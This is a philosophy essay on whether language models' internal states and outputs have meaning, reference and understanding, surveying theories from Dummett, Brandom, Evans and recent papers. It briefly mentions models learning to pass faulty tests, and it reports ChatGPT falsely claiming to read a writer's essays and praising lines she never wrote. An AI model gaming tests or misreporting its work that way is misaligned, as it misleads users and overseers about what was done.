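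The doubt about selection is that the feedback depends on what the people giving it believe. The formula for Direct Preference Optimization includes the answer that the judges preferred, and the facts affect it only through the judges. If most judges believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney". The frog's situation is different, because a pellet that looks like a fly still doesn't feed the frog.

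*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that a pretrained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human *beliefs*. It adds that a system might understand things without having states directed at the world. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model directly represents a class of appropriate text that its developers have constructed, rather than the world.

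One can reply that nearly all learning works through intermediate steps. Eating a fly helps a frog only by raising the energy in the frog's blood, but nobody concludes that the frog represents its blood. A child learns "dog" partly from her parents' approval, but her word is about dogs, not about what her parents think is a dog. So training a model on raters' judgments of its answers about Australia doesn't by itself make the model's states about raters.

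On Shea's approach, a state's content depends on which condition explains the pattern of rewards. If raters look up the answers in an atlas, the model is rewarded for "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, and a state that tracked popular opinion would lead the model to lose points. If raters go by their impressions, a state that tracked popular opinion would earn more points than one that tracked the facts. The same model could easily have both kinds of state, perhaps tracking the facts about capitals and popular opinion about whether a poem is any good. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the developers instructed the raters and how carefully the raters followed the instructions.

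### Checkable outcomes and tools

Developers now often train models with rewards that do not depend on anyone's opinion of a particular answer. A program checks whether the final number in a mathematical solution is correct, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Where the check is sound, a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward, which removes the doubt about popular belief. But a model that learns to pass faulty tests has states that track what passes, and on Shea's account the reward gives us no reason to say that those states represent correct code.

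*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a broader change in how models are trained with feedback. Earlier training treated an answer as a single decision. In newer training, a model acts over many steps in an environment that it can only partly observe and that its actions change. For example, when it books a flight, one fewer seat is available. The information it receives next depends on what it has done, and its reward can depend on the outcome.

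*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a small example involving models that operate Jira and Confluence, programs that companies use to track tasks and share documents. Models trained to predict text made mistakes such as leaving out required fields, calling nonexistent tools, and stopping after reading a single item. The researchers built five environments that imitate the two programs to train a model directly on whether it completed the work. In such training, an internal state that tracked whether a task was still open could survive because it helped the model deal with open tasks. Such a state would be a good candidate for a representation of something outside text, or at least outside prose.

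The environments were imitations, however, and the tasks belonged to no real company, so the resulting states may be about simulated tasks, as the words of Putnam's brain in a vat are about simulated vats. But unlike a simulated vat, tree or kitchen, an entry in a copy of a database is still a real database entry, with the same properties that matter to the work. A state that developed because it tracked open entries in the copy can therefore presumably track them in the original.

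Giving tools to an already trained model has less effect on what its states represent than one would expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model which passes commands to a robot body doesn't acquire new contents merely because the body moves. The movement would have to help select the model's states. They think this happens in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, a robot's joint positions and records of its actions together. On their view, some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot do things such as put a cup on a shelf.

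The contents of such states may not match ours. A model could track a feature of the world that helps it earn rewards but that people have no word for, much as a frog's signal may have no exact English translation. In that case, a researcher who asked whether a state represented cups or mugs would be choosing between two wrong answers.

It also becomes harder to say what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention as candidates the original model, a planning module, and the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools at a particular moment. Suppose the model in the Polish example has a search engine. Its parameters still make "Warsaw" the more likely answer, but it searches, finds a government page about the move, and answers "Kraków". If its training rewarded correct answers, an internal state from that training may misrepresent Poland even though the system containing it answers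 correctly.

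## Whether words need a speaker's intention to mean anything

Ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it may reply, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Nearly everyone would call that true. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that it is neither true nor false, because nothing makes "bat" stand for the animal instead of the thing that cricketers use. Their argument has two premises:

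1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

It follows that nothing a language model writes has literal meaning. The first premise applies to words in general, so giving a model cameras or a robot body would not by itself exempt its words.

### A bat in the window

Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal, although her listeners had every reason to understand it the other way, and her intention must have given it this meaning.

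Many other words work like this. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, so "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point also applies to unambiguous words. Marks on paper have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A speaker of British English who says "There is something in the boot" may mean the back of a car, while a speaker of Canadian English means footwear. They hold that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. But she cannot mean the back of a car when she is talking to Canadians who have no way of guessing that intention.

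These intentions need not be conscious. People don't consciously decide to follow the conventions of English before asking for the salt, and small children speak well without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call such intentions *implicit*. Suppose Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, both linked to the word "bat". When she says "bat", her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept led her to speak.

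I find their judgment about Sita persuasive, but it doesn't establish the first premise. It shows only that a speaker's intention can override what the surroundings suggest. When there is no such intention, the surroundings may still settle what the words mean.

Words can also mean something other than what the speaker intended. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a doctor who points to Room 9, looks at his watch and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should have it at six o'clock, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped at four, an hour ago. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Similarly, someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" by a slip of the tongue has used the word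 "bat" without intending to.

### What a model is supposed to lack

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. The program that cuts text into tokens keeps frequent letter sequences, such as "ee", whether or not they mean anything, so a model does not start with the units that carry meaning. The token "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. Engineers train the same kind of network on images, proteins and brain scans, and nothing in its vectors shows which kind of data the network is processing. Since a language model learns only to predict tokens, they think that if it intends anything, it intends to predict them.

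They also compare how a person, Sita, and a language model would answer someone who asks for directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita says that the F train goes to West 4th Street, near the university, because she remembers that it does. The model has information about sequences like "Ja", "ck", "son", and it picks among likely continuations partly at random. Sita might choose between several wordings of the same directions, but the model might choose between continuations that contradict each other.

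Some of these reasons are weak. "Bat", like "bank", has a single vector only when it enters the network. The point about proteins also applies to brains, since nerve cells use the same kind of electrical pulse for sights and sounds. And a system might get better at predicting text about the subway by keeping track of the subway. The contrast with Sita is more serious, but it is a matter of degree. If a model recommended the F train in all of a hundred differently worded replies, its choices would have the same thing in common as hers.

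### Learning from text that means nothing

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain how people learn so much from them. To do this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye return to Putnam's ants. If an ant's trail spelled "A bat is stuck in the window," Sita would probably read it as a sentence about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, whichever came to mind. She would then be pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning we attribute through such pretence *ersatz meaning*.

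Pretending that a chatbot's words have meaning is often useful. A reader who asked about flying mammals assumes that the reply answers her question and is probably true, so she takes "bat" to mean the animal. If she took it to mean the sports equipment, she would not strictly have misunderstood the reply, because there was nothing to understand. But she would have chosen a poor reading, since it makes the reply obviously false and she learns nothing from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that on their view a chatbot's replies are not testimony, and they leave open how exactly we get knowledge from them. Perhaps we get it in the way a sailor learns about the weather from a red sky. If so, the reader needs only that the strings are usually true when she reads them as she does.

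The ersatz view is harder to accept when a chatbot gets things wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word and praised particular lines that she had never written. On the ersatz view, ChatGPT produced strings that are false only under a pretence, so it did not say anything false to her. Stone and Stojnić think this gives critics of chatbots too little basis for complaint, because we can accuse ChatGPT of inventing a quotation only if its sentence means that the quotation is real.

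Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a pretence has right and wrong moves, as talk about a novel does. But if every competent reader has to pretend the same thing, and people rely on that pretence when they complain to the company, it is hard to distinguish from a convention about what the words mean.

### Reference without attitudes

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take nearly the opposite view. They think that theories of reference devised for people include conditions that only describe how people happen to refer, and that we should remove these conditions before applying the theories to machines. In a 2021 book, they propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. This proposal adapts Gareth Evans's account of names, and it lets "Peano" in a model's output refer to Peano whether or not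 the model intends it to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of what a model had learned under that name, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the relevant information is what the system is using when it writes the message, which comes from the customer's own record. This seems right, but it requires extending the principle beyond training.

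Another objection is that most effects do not represent their causes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the theory works only if the system stores information about Peano, and they deny that a model does. They give the same reply to the view that a model can borrow a name through a chain of speakers. Kripke required the borrower to intend to keep the name's reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people meet this requirement implicitly, by acquiring a concept of Peano that later guides their use of the name. A vaguer intention to belong to the community of English speakers would not be enough, because it would not determine which of the two meanings of "bat" a speaker is using.

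Their answer to conceptual-role semantics follows the same pattern. A model may follow the logical rules for "and", but so does an electrical AND-gate, whose two values could be high and low voltage. They conclude that "and" means *and* only if it joins things that are true or false, which they think a model's sentences are not. So this reply relies on the main argument and adds nothing to it. Anyone who thinks that the sentences "and" joins have meanings can think that "and" has one too.

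In newer work, Cappelen and Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be. The 2021 proposal needs no such explanation, because it allows words to refer without any intentions.

Jessica Pepp, a philosopher at Uppsala, has a more modest version of that idea. Hattiangadi and Schoubye class her paper *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) with views on which a model's words get their meaning much as copies do. Her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes two sources of meaning. On a "subjectivist" account, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a "consumerist" account, they get it from the language in use, whatever its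 users believe or intend. Pepp thinks that people's words have meaning in both ways, while a model's words have it only in the second. This preserves a difference between people and chatbots, but it assumes that a chatbot's output is in English and doesn't just look like English.

### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a language model's words could have meaning even if the model intends nothing by them. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology" like the printing press, which passes on what people have already said. They combine this with the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the resulting view *bibliotechnism*. If it is right, a model's words can have only *derivative* meaning, which comes from the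 words people wrote. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet because she uses it to write about him. The same word in a printed copy of her book refers to him because it is copied from hers, and it would still refer to him in a photocopy made by accident.

But language models write sentences that nobody has written before, and it is less clear how a new sentence could be a copy. Lederman and Mahowald approach this through a much simpler kind of program, the *n-gram model*. It chooses each word by looking at which words have followed the previous $n-1$ words in some body of text. What its output means depends on $n$:

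- If $n$ is 1,000, the program will in practice copy out one of its texts. Its sentences mean what the originals meant.
- If $n$ is 1, the program ignores the previous words and picks a word at random from the text each time. "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare, because it is a copy of a word that did. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that sentence would mean nothing, because the words came together by accident.
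- If $n$ is 2, each word depends on the one before. In "Shakespeare wrote plays", the program chose "plays" because of "wrote", without regard to "Shakespeare". Lederman and Mahowald lean towards saying that longer sentences of this kind mean nothing, but they regard it as a borderline case.

So a new sentence needs meaningful words and some "glue" to hold them together. A program that replaces the names in other people's sentences can provide the glue, because it preserves the structure of the original. If it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful. Preserving grammar is not always enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but not meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the text must be *intelligible*, meaning that someone could understand it in line with the conventions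 of the language. Language models nearly always write intelligibly, and they seem to get this from their training text, since a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

Lederman and Mahowald also answer the objection that tokens are not words. A photocopier responds to ink, not words, but its copies still contain words. They argue that whether the output contains words depends on whether the whole process preserves the right features.

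Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but they doubt that models respond to intelligibility. They argue that if people wrote exactly the same strings as we do, but the strings had wildly different meanings, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and write the same replies. This is true, but a photocopier would also print the same marks in that world. If that doesn't deprive photocopies of meaning, it shouldn't deprive a model's output of meaning either. However, a photocopy reproduces a message that somebody once meant, while a model can write something that nobody ever meant, such as that Plato was born in 1564.

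### A tower called Brindle

Copying existing text cannot explain how a model uses a name it has just invented. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the reaction that followed the Terror. They take this to be Robespierre. The training data probably never calls him Marion Starlight, so the name probably did not inherit its reference from there.

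At least the training data did mention Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. They assumed that models could do this and did not test it. Suppose that you ask for a castle, and the model draws one with two towers and writes, "The taller tower is Brindle." You ask what is on top of Brindle, and it answers correctly that there is a flag. Nobody had ever written about this tower, because it did not exist until a moment ago. If "Brindle" refers to it, something must have made the connection, and bibliotechnism requires this to be some person's attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

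| Whose intentions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The raters who gave feedback in training | A model without this training might do the task about as well. |
| The designers | One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build an identical one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's "Brindle" referred. |
| The user who asked for the castle | A random text generator might have produced the request by chance, and the name would seem to refer just the same. |
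| The reader | She could understand the same sentence if the wind had written it in sand, where it would mean nothing. |

They find the last option the most promising. It comes from Cappelen and Dever, who think that whether text is meaningful depends partly on what someone could come to know by reading it.

Another possible answer lies in the model's own sentence. "Taller" and "tower" are old words with derivative meaning, and "Brindle" might stand for whatever they describe, as "Jack the Ripper" stood for whoever committed the murders. But the detective *decided* to use the name that way. If the program that swaps names printed "Let us call the highest mountain Brindle", we would hardly think Everest had acquired a new name. The model differs from this program because what it writes later depends on how it introduced the name. It writes that there is a flag on Brindle because it gave that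 name to the taller tower and drew a flag there. If it had given the name to the other tower, its answer would have been different.

Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Brindle" to name the taller tower. They support this with *interpretationism*, a theory associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. We do not say that a falling apple wants to reach the ground, because gravity is at least as simple an explanation and gives better predictions. But when a woman buys a cup of coffee, it is far simpler to explain this by saying that she wants coffee than by describing her cells. Lederman and Mahowald think a model that coins names is more like the woman than the apple in this respect.

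They conclude that anyone who takes interpretationism seriously should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, but they do not claim that interpretationism is true. They also do not think that having intentions would make models clever or conscious, since they believe that spiders have intentions too.

### What the designers had in mind

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, defends the appeal to designers' intentions against such objections. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where they get messages from their bank that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message is about one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler's explanation is that the bank's staff, programmers and customers share an intention that these messages concern the right customers. Similarly, he holds that when his thermostat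 displays 70.3 degrees, it displays a truth because its makers designed it to. He thinks that a model's designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and that when they succeed, its sentences are true.

Wheeler rejects Koch's view that a model borrows names from the people who wrote its training text. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference whether the text means anything. But he thinks a model learns something like a theory of meaning from this data, and it could hardly have done so if the writers had not meant anything. He also cites ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is no better evidence than the documents it learned from.

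The bank's program has a slot for a name and fills it from a customer's record. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot has no such mechanism. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to Guinzburg, readers took it to mean her essays, but no engineer had decided that it should refer to them or chosen those words for the purpose. The thermostat is in between. It can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers chose a scale that covers every reading. A chatbot's makers can likewise intend its words to have their usual English meanings, which would cover "tower". For "Brindle" they would need a broader intention, that any name the chatbot makes up should refer to whatever it introduced the name for. They may well have one, but which tower "Brindle" refers to would still depend on what the model wrote.

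### Saying words and saying something

Mitchell Green, a philosopher of language at the University of Connecticut, thinks much of this debate conflates different kinds of meaning. His *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* distinguishes *linguistic meaning*, what a community conventionally uses words to say, from *speaker meaning*, what somebody is trying to get across. The two differ in Kripke's example, where speakers who mistake Smith for Jones use the name "Jones" to talk about Smith.

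He also uses a distinction that J. L. Austin drew among three things a speaker can do with a sentence:

- In a *phatic* act, she utters words as belonging to a certain language and in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Green can do this with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, if he knows that the first word is a noun and the second a verb.
- In a *locutionary* act, she also knows what the sentence means, which is that the dog is barking.
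- In an *illocutionary* act, she commits herself to something, for example by asserting that the dog is barking. An actor on stage does not do this.

The Swahili sentence is true or false, depending on the dog, even if Green utters it without understanding it, whereas dust that settles on a table in the same shape contains no words. Green argues that language models perform at least phatic acts, because they are sensitive to grammar, and that their words, including "and" and "perhaps" as well as "Peano", therefore have their usual linguistic meaning. Green says that the absence of speaker meaning does not imply the absence of linguistic meaning, so critics cannot infer that a model's text is meaningless just because nobody intends to communicate anything by it.

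He is not much worried by ambiguity. If a model has learned "Aristotle" from texts about both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the surrounding sentences will often show which man a reply is about. Sometimes there may be no fact of the matter, but people also say ambiguous things without noticing.

The weak point in Green's argument is that sensitivity to grammar does not connect a system to any particular language. Someone who had never heard of Swahili might invent a grammar and write a program that follows it, and the program might happen to print "Mbwa anabweka", but this would no more be Swahili than the dust is. Green needs to add that the system got its words from people who speak the language, which brings back the history he hoped to do without. *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (Koch, 2025) defends the causal account against Green and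 objects to his alternative.

### What would count as an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is harder to assess than it looks, because their account of implicit intentions requires so little. Sita's intention consists in a thought about an animal leading her to say "bat". This describes an internal state by its content and effects, without mentioning consciousness or deliberation. If an internal state about the animal led a language model to write "bat", it would be hard to deny that the model had an implicit intention in their sense. So the premise depends on whether a model's internal states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière, and also Williams, try to settle this by looking at training and at how a model uses those states.

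The philosopher Michael Bratman has a stricter notion of intention, as a commitment that rules out other options. If you intend to meet a friend at six, you don't buy a ticket for a film that starts at half past five. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions of this kind, because training rewards them for producing certain texts, not for conveying any particular thing. A chatbot that has learned that people like to hear "Yes" may start its answer with "Yes" whatever it goes on to say.

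Researchers could use the Marion Starlight example to test whether the model had settled on a person when it wrote the description. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him, so parts of the description fit either man. Researchers could rerun the conversation many times from the end of the description and ask who Starlight is. If the model sometimes answered "Robespierre" and sometimes "Saint-Just", it had probably not settled on anyone, and it would be hard to say whom the name referred to. If it always answered "Robespierre", that might only be because he is the obvious guess. The evidence would be better if the model consistently named someone whom other models would not have guessed from the same description. An interpretationist would probably accept such consistent behaviour as an intention, but someone who thinks that intentions need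 consciousness would not.

### One relation or two

The first premise depends on how reference by words is related to reference by speakers. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice explained speaker meaning by the speaker's intention to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. He hoped to explain what words mean by what speakers mean by them. If there is only one relation, so that a word refers on an occasion only because somebody refers with it, then the chatbot's "bat" refers to bats only if the chatbot does. The doctor's instructions and the mistake about Smith suggest that there are two relations, since in those cases the words and the speaker differ in what they refer to.

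Even if there are two, they are not independent. "Bat" would mean nothing if people had never used it to talk about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about that, but they also claim that each use of the word needs an intention behind it, which goes further. A pound coin is worth something only because people accept pound coins. Yet if a machine at the mint stamps one by mistake when nobody is there, that coin is worth a pound too, whereas a disc of metal that happened to cool into the same shape would be worth nothing. If words are like coins in this way, a chatbot's "bat" can refer to bats while the ant's cannot. This is harder to say about "Brindle", because nobody had used that word as a name for the tower before the model did.

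## Whether a model's use of words can show that it grasps what they are about

A chatbot's word "bat" might refer to bats because of how English speakers use it, even if the chatbot has no idea what a bat is. According to Dummett's manifestation requirement, everything that belongs to understanding a word can show up in its use. If that is right, it seems we should be able to tell whether a chatbot understands "bat" by watching how it uses the word.

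Dummett aimed the requirement at the idea that people grasp truth conditions that nobody could ever detect. He assumed that we understand our own sentences and asked what that understanding consists in. People dispute whether a language model understands its sentences at all, so applying the requirement to models extends his argument. He might not have welcomed the extension, since he thought that understanding is conscious.

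Dummett's argument, extended to language models, can favour either side. If two speakers who use a word in exactly the same way must mean the same by it, then a model that used "bat" exactly as competent speakers do would lack nothing that they have. A critic who said it was only manipulating symbols would be appealing to a hidden ingredient of meaning, which Dummett would not allow for people. But use includes more than writing sentences. A competent speaker says "There's a bat in the attic" when she sees one, and then opens a window to let it out. She can explain why she thinks it is a bat, and she withdraws the claim if it turns out to be a glove. A model that wrote excellent paragraphs about bats but did none of this would have shown only part of the use.

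### Into language and out again

In a 1954 essay on language games, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished several things that a speaker learns to do. She learns to go from the world to language, as when she sees a bat and says "That's a bat." She learns to go from one sentence to another, such as "That's a mammal." She also learns to go from language to action, as when she says "I'll open the window" and opens it. Applied to language models, his division gives roughly this picture:

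| System | World to language | Within language | Language to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Only about text, such as a user's spelling | Yes | Only in text, such as answering in French after saying it will |
| Model that also takes images | Can describe a photograph | Yes | Same as a text-only model |
| Model with tools | Can report what a search or a program returned | Yes | Can run code or send an email |

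A text-only model can use words about language, such as "sentence" and "French", in all of Sellars's ways. If a user types "recieve" and the model points out the mistake, it has responded to something that is really there, although it receives tokens and not letters. If it promises an answer in three sentences and writes five, it has failed to do what it said. The model may therefore show a better grasp of "sentence" and "French" than of "bat".

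Applying the right word to a thing is not enough either. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who built on Sellars's work, imagines a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. He thinks the parrot is not reporting a colour, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that they are not green. A model that takes images can do more than the parrot, because it can also infer that a red thing is coloured and not green. Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubts about images concern what gives internal states their content, whereas Dummett's requirement depends on whether the model can recognise a bat when it sees one.

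### Meaning as inference

Brandom's own theory, *inferentialism*, holds that a sentence gets its meaning from the reasons people give and ask for. Understanding "This apple is green" means knowing what would entitle you to say it, what else saying it commits you to, and that you may not also say the apple is red. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments. The theory resembles Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual-role view, but the roles belong to a public practice, which brings it closer to Dummett.

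Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism suits language models better than truth-conditional theories do. People accept the inference that someone who has twenty dollars can buy a twenty-dollar paperback, though it is formally invalid because it leaves out the premise that there is a bookshop nearby. Models learn such inferences from text, without programmed rules of logic. They can also connect a pronoun with earlier words without pointing at anything. For example, in "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", the model BERT links "it" to "that" and "pig".

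Brandom's inferentialism allows perception to contribute to meaning. Arai and Tsugawa therefore think a text-only model fits only a more extreme version that leaves perception out, while a model that takes images could fit Brandom's version.

They go further and conclude that models use language without representing the world. They point out that if we replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-colored. This is true, but a child who had never seen an apple would say the same if everyone told her so. The example shows that the model cannot check what it has read, but its mistake could still be about apples, just as Martha's false belief is still about Obama.

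Arai and Tsugawa also propose a *consensus* theory of truth for chatbots, on which a claim is correct or incorrect according to the feedback people give. Negative feedback then works like a sanction for breaking a rule. But on this theory, any mistake that all the raters shared would be correct. Brandom tries to avoid this problem by separating what people treat as correct from what is correct, but it is hard to see how raters' scores could establish more than what the raters treat as correct. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other difficulties, including whether a language model is a rational agent, as Brandom requires speakers to be.

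Bender and Koller said that the octopus could not help an islander fight off a bear because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, replies that most people could not give good advice about bears either, and we do not conclude that they don't understand English. Gubelmann then adds two more islanders, C and D, who are experts at fending off bears and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them for long enough, it could give good advice without any contact with sticks.

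He thinks that anyone who still feels that something is missing must be assuming that words get their meaning from a mapping onto things. If they get it from a community's norms for using them, the problem disappears. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes his positive view as the claim that these norms leave traces in the training data, which a model can learn. The norms surely do leave traces, since people correct each other in writing all the time. But someone can learn from transcripts how a community treats mistakes without ever having been held responsible for a mistake.

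Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by relying on text that people have already connected to the world. They represent a person's situation by $h$. Let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the claims that an ideally placed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ the claims that a reader gets from a model's answer. The answer is sound if

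$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

A model could meet this condition for every question, and Floridi and his colleagues would still hold that its competence derives from human experience and human norms. A follower of Dummett would ask how this difference between the model and people shows in their use of words. Floridi and his colleagues could answer by pointing to their diagram, which includes a direct route from people to the world, through experience, but no such route for the model. If the model lacks only this route, it lacks a part of use, namely Sellars's moves from the world to language.

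### Consumers of names

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that a model trained only to predict text has internal states about the world. He thinks its words are meaningful anyway, because theories of language set different conditions than theories of thought do.

One of the theories Grindrod applies comes from Gareth Evans's later work. A *naming practice* is a body of information that a community associates with a name. *Producers* deal with the thing itself, can recognise it, and add information to the practice, while *consumers* rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", yet we still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. His evidence is that they can answer questions about the things named and rephrase or expand the answers on request. Even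 BERT and GPT-2 gave promising results when researchers prompted them to classify names as those of people, places or organisations.

Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which practice they are using when several people or things share a name. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that what comes later in the conversation could settle which practice is in use.

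"Consumer" describes a text-only model well, but it may not fit every newer system. If a model monitoring images from a telescope spotted a comet that nobody had seen, and found it again the following night, it would be recognising the comet and adding information about it from its own observations. That looks like what Evans's producers do.

According to the other theory, Ruth Millikan's, people keep reproducing a form of words because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. They keep making statements, for example, because statements often give hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a word has meaning if this usefulness helps to explain why it occurred. Such usefulness plays no part in explaining the ant's trail, but Grindrod thinks it helps to explain a language model's choice of words, because the model has learned a lot about the circumstances in which people use them.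 A program that picks each word based only on the one before has probably not learned enough. Grindrod doesn't say how much would be enough, and he admits that a model meets the condition in a "non-human way".

On either theory, a model's words can be meaningful even if the model grasps very little. The man in the market refers to Feynman without being able to tell him from Gell-Mann. Finding out how much a model grasps requires testing it.

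### Defining a haiku and recognising one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. They argue that an exam can test a person's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two are enough to reveal it.

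An *interpretation* of a concept is a function $f$ that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that human beings might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

$$\text{if } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no human does, it may answer every question in $S$ correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin's sham villages.

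Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" has the same form. A few correct sums are logically compatible with infinitely many functions, but they are good evidence that a person can add, because people who get small sums right do not then say that 68 + 57 is 5. We have much less experience of how language models that get small sums right answer other sums.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

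| Task | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 28 per cent (guessing would give 50) |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40 per cent |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 40 per cent |

The published figure for classification, 0.55, is twice the error rate, which the researchers doubled so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o accurately explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem. It then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme.

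Another test measured inconsistency. A model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, had to say which it was. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini.

These results are evidence against the idea that a good definition shows understanding. Dummett would hardly be surprised, since reciting a definition is a small part of using a word. A lack of sight and hearing can't explain all the failures. It might explain those with rhyme, which a model has never heard, but one can describe a game with a dominant strategy completely in writing.

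The comparison with people is weaker. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but their main results include no human scores. Many people can explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is but could not write four lines of one. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates may be a poor guide to how current systems perform. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models built to reason at length before answering, was somewhat better at classifying than the related DeepSeek-V3, about the same at generating, and worse at editing.

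More recent evidence concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think. A model may say correctly that a shopper cannot know that the crisps in a sealed packet are mouldy, but still predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on a test called SimpleToM, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions that required applying it. On another test, OpenToM, the differences between recognising and applying were at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did better at one kind of applied question than at questions about understanding.

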